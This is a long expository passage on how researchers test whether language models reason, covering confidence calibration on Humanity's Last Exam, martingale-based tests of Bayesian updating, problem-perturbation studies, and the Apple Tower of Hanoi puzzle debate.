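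Training on confidence may also change how a model works on a problem. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained models on confidence labels without showing them examples of self-checking. The models began to write longer answers and check their work when their confidence was low, and to write shorter answers when it was high. Both calibration and accuracy improved on GSM8K and on two benchmarks the models had not trained on. The extra work may account for the higher accuracy, so this is not clear evidence that better calibration improves reasoning.

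### Accuracy and calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions compiled by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page publishes each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on the model's stated confidence. The error is a root-mean-square version of ECE. It is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

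The table gives some of Scale's results as of 1 May 2026, reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, 100 minus the accuracy, is the calibration error the model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44 | 51 | 53.56 |
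| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32 | 38 | 55.68 |
| Muse Spark | 40.56 | 50 | 59.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20 | 47 | 63.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 | 75.63 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.32 | 79 | 91.68 |
| Nova Pro | 4.40 | 80 | 95.60 |

All these models are badly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration was only slightly better than if it had claimed certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro had about the same accuracy but a much lower calibration error. On Scale Labs' leaderboard from late 2026, a model with 46.50% accuracy has a calibration error of 20, while Gemini, with 46.44% accuracy, has an error of 51. The most accurate model on that leaderboard, at 54.80%, has an error of 39.

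Across the whole table, less accurate models tend to have larger calibration errors, partly for an arithmetic reason. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 86 points if it gets 4% right and 45 points if it gets 45% right, so its error can fall by almost half without any change in its stated confidence.

Older results also show that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.32% of questions right, with a calibration error of 50. Another model got 20.32% right, with an error of 34. The late-2026 leader answers more than twice as many questions correctly as that second model, but its calibration error is higher.

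These errors probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. Scale accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. A model that is usually right on exam-like questions, and states its confidence accordingly, would look overconfident on a set chosen this way. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. An earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and that the benchmark's team partly replicated this finding. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question scores worse on both accuracy and calibration. These problems make the absolute figures doubtful, but they cannot easily explain a 31-point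 gap between two equally accurate models on the same test.

### Calibration on recall and on multi-step problems

Humanity's Last Exam mixes specialised knowledge with problems that require long working, so its overall calibration error cannot show whether models are better calibrated on recall than on reasoning. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia. When the same models wrote out a chain of thought, they became poorly calibrated on mathematics and were underconfident in their answers. The mathematics problems were the same each time, so the subject matter cannot be the cause.

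The underconfidence arises partly from how the agreement measure works. Suppose that, on every problem, 60 of 100 chains of thought reach the right answer and the wrong answers scatter over many numbers. The most common answer is then always right, but its measured confidence is only 0.6, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. For someone who samples a single reply, however, 0.6 is the correct probability that the reply is right. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that the most common answer on GSM8K was almost always correct but often had only a modest share of the samples. Models with later training were also underconfident on GSM8K when they used chains of thought, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

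Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether good calibration goes with a model's ability to predict its own answers. They added a small trainable component to base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The component did not need the correct answers. Where it predicted the distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

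This considerably weakens the inference from good calibration to reasoning. Writing out the steps lets a model find answers it could not have produced immediately, and for the same reason makes those answers hard to predict from the question. In these experiments, good calibration went with answering immediately, where multi-step reasoning is least expected. Inferring from poor calibration that a model cannot reason is no safer. The model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* was often confidently wrong before its calibration training, but the training reduced those errors without making it worse at the problems, so its earlier overconfidence was poor evidence about its ability to solve them.

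The evidence on stated confidence is mixed for models trained to write long chains of thought. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* used prompts to ask for no reasoning, two or three sentences, or longer working, and argues that more reasoning makes models overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, in most settings tested, models trained to reason at length stated better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without such training. These results do not strictly conflict, because the first paper varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for, while the second compared models with different training. Neither result would establish whether the written steps are sound.

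A better test for reasoning would compare a model's confidence across attempts at the same question. In the multiplication example, a model that only recognises the type of problem could give 0.6 after every attempt. Like the forecaster who gave every claim 0.7, it would be calibrated but have no resolution, and its Brier score would be 0.24. A model that detected its errors would give a high number after writing 1,350 and a low one after writing 1,340, and could bring its Brier score close to zero. That would be evidence that the model's computation registers the mistake, but it would not show whether the model had redone the multiplication or used some feature of the text that often accompanies errors.

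## Testing whether a model updates its beliefs consistently

A consistency test compares a model's probabilities with one another, rather than with outcomes as a calibration test does, so the tester can run it without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model gives heads a 30% chance, then writes down a few made-up flips of the same coin and, on average, gives heads 40%. Its prediction has changed without it receiving any new information about the coin. Many consistency tests use coins or similarly simple devices because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to compare with the model's.

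### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A model treats observations as exchangeable if it gives a sequence the same probability in any order. This suits repeated flips of one coin with an unknown bias, because the order of the heads and tails carries no information about the bias.

Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior). After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip lands heads. The sequence head, head, tail then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tail, head, head has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

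*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses exchangeability as a test for Bayesian prediction, based on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The theorem implies that a model predicts as if it were updating a prior over the coin's bias exactly when it treats the flips as exchangeable, however long the sequence.

Exchangeability is awkward to check directly, so Falck and colleagues test one of its consequences. The martingale property requires a model's prediction to stay the same on average when it conditions on data it has generated itself. With a uniform prior and 15 heads in 50 flips, the probability of heads next is 16/52, or about 0.308. Now let the model make up a 51st flip using its own probabilities. With probability 16/52 it writes heads, and its next prediction rises to 17/53. With probability 36/52 it writes tails, and the prediction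 falls to 16/53. The average is

16/52 × 17/53 + 36/52 × 16/53 = 16/52

The same holds for any number of made-up flips and for any prior. If the model starts as though it had already seen 7 heads and 3 tails, its prediction after the 50 flips is 22/60, and its average prediction after one made-up flip is also 22/60.

Falck and colleagues use a hypothetical drug trial to show why this might matter in practice. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model violates the martingale property, it is not treating the patients as exchangeable, and its forecast for a patient can depend on which missing patient it fills in first.

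### Coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion weights each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the coin experiment, the prompt explained that the flips were independent and had the same unknown probability of heads, then listed n observed flips. The model then generated m more. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the observed flips each time.

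They computed three statistics. Write z_i for the i-th generated flip, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let J be the number of generated sequences. The first statistic measures drift:

T1 = (2 / Jm) Σ_sequences Σ_{i ≤ m/2} (z_i − z_{i+m/2})

T1 is the share of heads in the first half of a generated sequence minus the share in the second half, averaged over sequences. If the share rises from 31% to 38%, T1 is −0.07. If the martingale property holds, the expected value of T1 is zero.

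The second statistic looks for dependence between flips that changes with distance:

T2 = (1 / Jm) Σ_sequences Σ_i (z_{i+1} − z_{i+k}) z_i

A generated head counts as evidence about the coin's bias, so it should make later heads somewhat more likely. But it should affect the next flip no more than the flip k places later. T2 is positive if the effect fades with distance.

The third statistic, T3, measures how uncertain the model is about the coin's bias. The researchers computed the share of heads in each generated sequence and took the range that contains the middle half of those shares. This range should narrow as the model receives more real flips. For a Bayesian model, it roughly halves when the number of real flips and the length of the generated sequences both quadruple.

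To judge the first two statistics, they generated 300 full sets of sequences from a reference Bayesian model with a uniform prior and took the interval that contained 95% of its results. The choice of prior mattered little because all reasonable priors give nearly the same predictions after a moderate number of flips.

In the main coin experiment, the models saw 50 flips of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads. When they generated 25 more flips, most of their results fell within the reference interval. The main exception was GPT-4 on the 0.3 and 0.5 coins, and the smaller GPT-3 also did badly. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips.

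Occasional errors could partly explain why departures from Bayesian prediction grow with sequence length. Falck and colleagues note that if a model has a small chance p of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, that chance is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. But when Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after seeing 100, their flips drifted consistently towards the outcome labelled 1, which occasional errors alone would not cause.

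The second experiment used numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. This is harder because the model has to write each number as several tokens. With a true mean of −1, 100 observed numbers and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 failed in another way, because its generated numbers had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian model given a known variance of 1 would generate numbers with a variance above 1, since its uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread. With a true mean of 0, the models often passed when the sequences were short.

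The third experiment described the task in words. The prompt listed patients, each with or without a fever and with or without a new disease. The disease affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the others. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the reference model. The paper's main text reports 80 observed patients and 40 generated ones, while its appendix reports 100 and 50, with 80 generated sequences. In both versions, the models generated only half as many patients as they had seen, so long sequences cannot explain the deviation.

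The researchers computed T3 only for a fair coin and short sequences, where the models roughly satisfied the martingale property. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more certain too slowly as the number of observed flips grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. An unusual prior would not explain GPT-3.5's results, because its early confidence would require a strong prior centred near the true bias, and such a prior would not have left its uncertainty too large later on.

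GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models in the group trained to follow instructions. This agrees with the finding that such training can harm calibration, although these two models also differ from the others in other ways.

### Poor priors and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They argue that models update on coin flips much as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error comes from the models' initial beliefs.

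They first measured the probability that several open-weight models gave to heads, using 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt helped little. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Showing the models the results of previous flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved their predictions, but even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the coin's bias.

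The researchers then changed the coin halfway. Heads had a probability of 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. They compared each model's predictions with a rule that keeps a weight α for heads and β for tails, and updates them after every flip:

α ← γα + 1 if heads, γα if tails

β ← γβ + 1 if tails, γβ if heads

The prediction is α/(α + β). This is ordinary Bayesian updating when γ = 1. When γ is smaller, older flips count less. After many flips, the total weight of past flips approaches 1/(1 − γ), so a model with γ = 0.5 predicts as if it had seen only two flips. The table gives the fitted values of γ and the total weight each one implies.

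| Model | Fitted γ | Total weight of past flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The discount on old flips seems too large to call slight, as Gupta and colleagues do, because half of these models base their predictions on the equivalent of two flips or fewer. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change would also discount old flips, but hardly this much for a coin that changes once in 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction training shortens a model's memory. It did so for Llama and Gemma, but it lengthened Mistral's.

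Poor priors do not explain Falck and colleagues' results either. As the 22/60 example shows, a model with a badly wrong prior still satisfies the martingale property, so an initial bias towards heads cannot produce a later drift.

A model with a short memory violates exchangeability but still satisfies the martingale property. With weights of 16 and 36, its prediction is 0.308. If γ is 0.9, a made-up head changes the prediction to 15.4/47.8 = 0.322, and a made-up tail changes it to 14.4/47.8 = 0.301. Weighted by their probabilities, these again average 0.308. The model would therefore have expected values of zero on T1 and T2, even though its predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips. T3 would detect the short memory, because each made-up flip would keep changing the prediction, so the generated sequences would differ widely however many real flips the model was given.

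### What sensitivity to order costs

Another reply accepts that models violate exchangeability and asks how much this harms their predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, a paper revised in 2026, measure the harm in bits. If Bayes' rule gives each outcome a probability b and the model gives it q, the model's average extra loss is

Σ_outcomes b × log2(b / q)

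Suppose Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 0.3. The model gives 0.2 when the prompt lists the flips in one order and 0.4 when it lists them in another. The extra loss is 0.041 bits in the first case and 0.031 in the second, an average of 0.036. But the average of the two predictions is 0.3, which has no extra loss. In this sense, a model can be Bayesian only "in expectation". The paper proves that the average loss for single orderings always equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a non-negative penalty for using one ordering.

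In its experiments, the total extra loss after 256 flips was small, at 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight version. For comparison, a single fair flip carries 1 bit of uncertainty.

The close match after 256 flips is not strong evidence of Bayesian updating, because by then Bayes' rule gives almost the same answer as the share of heads so far. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the two rules after only a few flips, when the share of heads can give absurd predictions, such as a zero probability of tails after four heads. With four flips in the prompt, both models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the share of heads by about 0.14 bits. They were about equally close to a rule that adds one to each count before taking the share. But that rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), is also the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior, so the comparison cannot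 separate counting from Bayesian updating.

The paper traces the order effects to positional encodings, which give a transformer information about each token's position in the text. The researchers restarted the position numbers at every example without changing Qwen2.5-7B's weights. Predictions then varied about 21 times less with the order of the examples, and accuracy fell slightly. The same change made the model much worse at a control task where the first example did matter.

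They also trained small transformers on coin flips with and without positional encodings. Order had no measurable effect in the transformers without encodings, but it had some effect with each of the four standard encodings. The first result is unsurprising, because the researchers designed those networks to combine the positions in a way that ignores order. Changing Qwen's position numbers gives better evidence about real language models.

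This explanation covers only part of what Falck and colleagues found. They had already shuffled the observed flips for every generated sequence, so their statistics average over orderings, and some models still drifted. Chlon and colleagues score predictions of flips drawn from real coins, whereas the drift appears when a model continues from its own output, so a model could do well on their task and still drift.

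### Predictable changes of mind

The martingale property also applies to opinions about things other than coins. If a forecaster can predict that she will be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident today. Her belief may change greatly, but she should not know in advance in which direction.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this to test what happens to a model's beliefs while it writes a chain of thought. For many questions, they record a belief b_prior before a step of reasoning and the change Δb that follows, and fit the line

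Δb = β1 × b_prior + β0 + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β1, which should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive slope means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.07, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains on average 0.056 more per step than one that starts at 0.1.

Reasoning that leads to definite conclusions can still have a score of zero. In the earlier multiplication example, careful checking would ideally raise the model's confidence from 0.6 to 1 in 60 cases and lower it to 0 in the other 40. Confidence changes by at least 0.4 in every case, but the average stays at 0.6.

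He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1, instead of inferring beliefs from token probabilities. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in three settings. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper after reading its abstract and reviews.

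With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, setting and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for Reddit opinions. Under the same prompt, every model scored higher on Reddit opinions than on forecasts. Telling models to think critically lowered the average only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. Contrary to what one would expect, the three negative scores all occurred when the prompt told a model reviewing papers to stick to its first view.

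The researchers also had two copies of a model debate each question. In forecasting, this removed the pattern. Of the 18 scores, 12 were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. The cause of entrenchment in chain of thought is therefore not a fixed feature of these models.

Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores, because they tend to lower the slope. If the judge rates the first belief too high, the next rating will usually be lower. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the Martingale Score to models that choose experiments. It corrects for this error by using an earlier belief reading to isolate the part of the prior that is not noise.

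A systematic error is more worrying. Writers often start cautiously and commit to an answer only at the end. If a model imitates this style, the judge may rate its belief as rising from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the model would have given 0.8 if asked at any point. The judge's ratings correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), but the human raters could have made the same error.

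Greater entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. Combinations with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, while those with entrenchment scores around 0.04 had Brier scores above 0.25. He et al. call the relationship causal, but their evidence is a correlation across models and prompts. A causal link is plausible, because if a model's reasoning raises a well-calibrated belief from 0.7 to 0.8 without new evidence, its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.22.

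The biochemistry paper adds a test that can also detect erratic updating. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the sum of the squared changes in a belief b with the fall in the uncertainty b(1 − b). For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. For example, if evidence moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, the squared change is 0.09, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If a belief instead swings from 0.5 to 0.9 and back, the squared changes add up to 0.32, but the uncertainty is still 0.25.

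### Newer tests and newer models

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, all released before 2026, with 3 to 70 billion weights. It showed each model up to 100 coin flips, one at a time, and compared the model's predictions with (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n flips. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

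In another task, the models had to work out which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably make better predictions from it. Scoring the two steps separately distinguishes the ability to infer a hidden fact from the ability to use it, which a single score would combine.

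The models in these coin tests had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, which may be the main limit on what we can learn about current systems from the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared models with and without long reasoning, including GPT-5. In their task, the player chooses which of four buttons to press, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to identify the 90% button after 2 to 15 presses. Each button starts with a 1/4 probability of being the 90% button. One red from button A raises its probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375, and a second red raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.52.

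A player who followed the best possible strategy would succeed 67.8% of the time. The human participants and the best models both succeeded about 61% of the time. The losses came from choosing uninformative buttons and from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Across eight models, long reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. After 15 presses, the button GPT-5 chose had a Bayesian probability of 52% on average without long reasoning and 80% with it. Sample transcripts suggest that the models improved by combining the evidence in their written reasoning.

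A model that cannot update well in one step may therefore do so when it can keep a tally. In the Martingale Score experiments, however, beliefs became entrenched during written reasoning. The results may differ because tallying button presses has a correct method and a checkable result, whereas a model arguing about a Reddit post can always find another reason to favour its first opinion.

Other recent tests cover more general forms of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks whether frontier models obey the law of total probability,

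P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z)

where z runs over the possible answers to some other question. The calculation with the made-up 51st flip is a special case, in which z is heads or tails. The general law lets a tester check a forecast about an election, say, by splitting it into cases according to the state of the economy. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to one question, which removes the need for exchangeable data.

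*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests both consistency and learning, and its models include two families from 2026, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. One part looks for Dutch books, sets of bets that each seem fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. In another part, models try to identify a hidden animal over 20 questions, or one of eight made-up protein classes from up to six experiments. The researchers ran the recent open models on these updating tasks both with and without reasoning, a comparison the older coin studies lack.

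### What a pass or a failure establishes

A clear violation of the martingale property shows that a model is not doing Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data on that task, but the model may still be able to reason. The adding machine that carries digits has no probabilities to update, yet it reaches its sums through steps that support them. The people in Guiomar and colleagues' experiment fell short of the Bayesian optimum, and they can evidently reason.

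A failure counts more directly against the claim that a model reasons soundly across many subjects. Probability is one of those subjects, and estimating the unknown bias of a coin is among its easiest problems. Falck and colleagues told their models that the flips were independent and came from one coin. A model that lets its own made-up flips shift its estimate has not applied that information correctly. But the failure concerns one model answering in one format, and the result for GPT-4 from 2024 should not be assumed to apply to a current model that can write out the count.

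Passing proves even less by itself. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 learns nothing from the flips, yet it satisfies the martingale property because nothing it generates changes its prediction. It also treats every sequence as exchangeable, has a Martingale Score of zero, and passes the test that compares movement with uncertainty, since both are zero. By de Finetti's theorem, it is even Bayesian, with a prior so certain that no evidence can change it.

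T3 would not easily detect this predictor. Suppose the predictor is given 100 flips of a fair coin and generates 50 more. The share of heads in its generated sequences has a standard deviation of 0.071, compared with 0.086 for the Bayesian model, which also accounts for uncertainty about the coin's bias. Both figures shrink at the same rate as the sequences get longer, so a tester who looked only at the rate would see no difference.

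Changing the evidence is simpler. After 15 heads in 50 flips the prediction should be 16/52, and after 35 heads it should be 36/52. The constant predictor gives the same answer both times. A useful test therefore checks both that predictions respond to real evidence by the right amount and that they do not drift in response to the model's own output.

A model that met both requirements might still be using a rule that works only for coins. It could count the heads, add one, and divide by the number of flips plus two, without representing the possible biases. This rule gives the Bayesian answer for a uniform prior, so a tester can't distinguish the two using coin flips under that prior. The tester could instead state that the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. After one head, the counting rule still gives a 2/3 chance of another head, while Bayes' rule gives 5/6. Passing many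 such variations would make a narrow rule less likely.

Wu (2026) raises a more philosophical limit in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. Bayes' rule describes how probabilities change over a set of hypotheses that already mean something to the learner. Correct predictions do not explain how the learner came to understand those hypotheses, or whether it believes them in any fuller sense. Whether a model needs such understanding to reason is open to dispute. The narrower definition of reasoning used here requires only that the model compute the relevant quantities, such as the count of heads or the probability of each bias, and use them to reach its prediction.

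## Behavioural tests that change the problem or the written reasoning

Coin flips give a tester exact answers to compare with a model's, but they cover only a small part of reasoning. In a more general test, the tester takes a problem that the model gets right, changes a detail and asks again. If the problem is about Ann's apples, the answer should stay the same when Ann is renamed and change by a known amount when she gets three more apples. A model that relies on the wording or on remembered numbers will get some of the changed problems wrong.

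The tester can also keep the problem the same and change the chain of thought. Suppose a model has worked out 27 × 48 as 1,350 − 54, as in the earlier example. The tester changes 1,350 to 1,340 and lets the model finish. If the answer comes from the written steps, it should now be 1,286. If the model still writes 1,296, it either got the product in some other way or corrected the mistake. This test usually requires an open-weight model.

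### New numbers and new rules

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Models were generally less accurate on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered it the most, by up to 65%. For example, when a problem about picking kiwis included the remark that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five.

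*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the rules instead. One of its tasks was addition in base nine, where 27 + 48 is 76, because 7 and 8 make one nine with six left over. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine. People would also do worse in an unfamiliar base, so the drop alone does not show that GPT-4 was reciting base-ten sums. The wrong answers can be more informative, since a model that answers 75 has added in base ten, while one that answers 66 has failed to carry. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the studies now matter mainly for their designs.

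New exams provide a similar test, though they aren't designed for this purpose. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Apple, compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People scored higher in 2025, which suggests that the later edition was easier, but the models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 problems were in their training text.

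A model that solves many versions of a problem is less likely to be using a shortcut, but testers can never rule one out this way. Suppose a shortcut fails on 1% of all possible versions. A tester who tries 100 random versions has a 37% chance of seeing no failure (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and one who tries 300 has a 5% chance. This calculation covers only the versions that the tester's template can produce, so testing a model on base-ten sums would never reveal that it cannot add in base nine.

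### Testing base models

Changing a problem can also show that a right answer required no logic. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) had base models continue texts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," from which "Sam made dinner" follows. They then replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner." In the changed text, "Ann had lunch" does not follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch.

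A simple rule produces both conclusions: find the name that has appeared only once, then copy the words that came after it. Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on 7,600 pairs of such texts. Most of the models usually gave the conclusion the rule predicts, whether or not it was valid, so testing only the valid half of each pair would have made them appear to reason logically. The few exceptions were no better at logic and tended to garble the sentence, for example by changing the tense or mixing up lunch and dinner.

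Chan and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers should mainly test models trained to follow instructions, and cannot assume that a base model's failures will persist after such training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and good textbooks include wrong answers to explain what is wrong with them. The model may therefore continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". If the marking program reads only the letter C, it records a reasoning error, even though the text goes on to reject that answer.

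This is a good reason to distrust failures. Chan and colleagues' own test illustrates the problem, because few writers would continue a text that ends in "Therefore," by saying that no conclusion follows. The models might have answered correctly if asked directly whether the conclusion was valid. Chan and colleagues also argue that a base model's correct conclusions are only a by-product of predicting text. That seems less persuasive as a general argument, because a base model that added numbers by carrying digits would be doing addition, whatever its training had rewarded.

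### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules, and wrote programs that checked every move. The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

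There is a simple method for any number of disks. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there. The solver has to swap two groups of coloured pieces along a line in Checker Jumping and rearrange stacks of blocks in Blocks World.

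The main comparison used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as a similar pair. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the long chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain size, both versions failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

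Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. OpenAI's o3-mini did this most. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, accuracy did not improve on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The models only had to carry out the steps, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

The models also failed earlier on some puzzles than on others, and the length of the solution does not explain the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk tower before its first mistake. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seen few of them. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of steps, as one would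 expect if the models relied on remembered solutions.

### Impossible puzzles, output limits and slips

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the original Apple paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve with a boat for three, and counted the models' answers as failures. The revised Apple paper limits the puzzle to five pairs or fewer, but replies that most models had already failed at three.

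Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit, or stopped early because they expected to reach it. At about ten tokens a move, a full solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests instead that the models deliberately abbreviated their answers, and cites one that wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Abbreviating can explain incomplete lists of moves, but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake on the eight-disk tower typically came around move 40 of 255.

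Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, although he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could state the method correctly, though they could have written the program from memory, since it appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues were instead testing whether a model could carry out the method.

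Lawsen's comment is correct about the impossible puzzles, but its reputation has suffered for other reasons. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls the comment error-ridden and says it was written as a joke.

Accumulated mistakes could also explain the collapse, even without an output limit or a lack of reasoning. If a player knows the right method but makes a mistake on 1% of moves and never recovers from one, the chance of finishing is 0.99 raised to the number of moves.

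| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This looks much like the collapse that Apple reported. Marcus, who took the Apple paper as a severe blow to language models, concedes in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the method.

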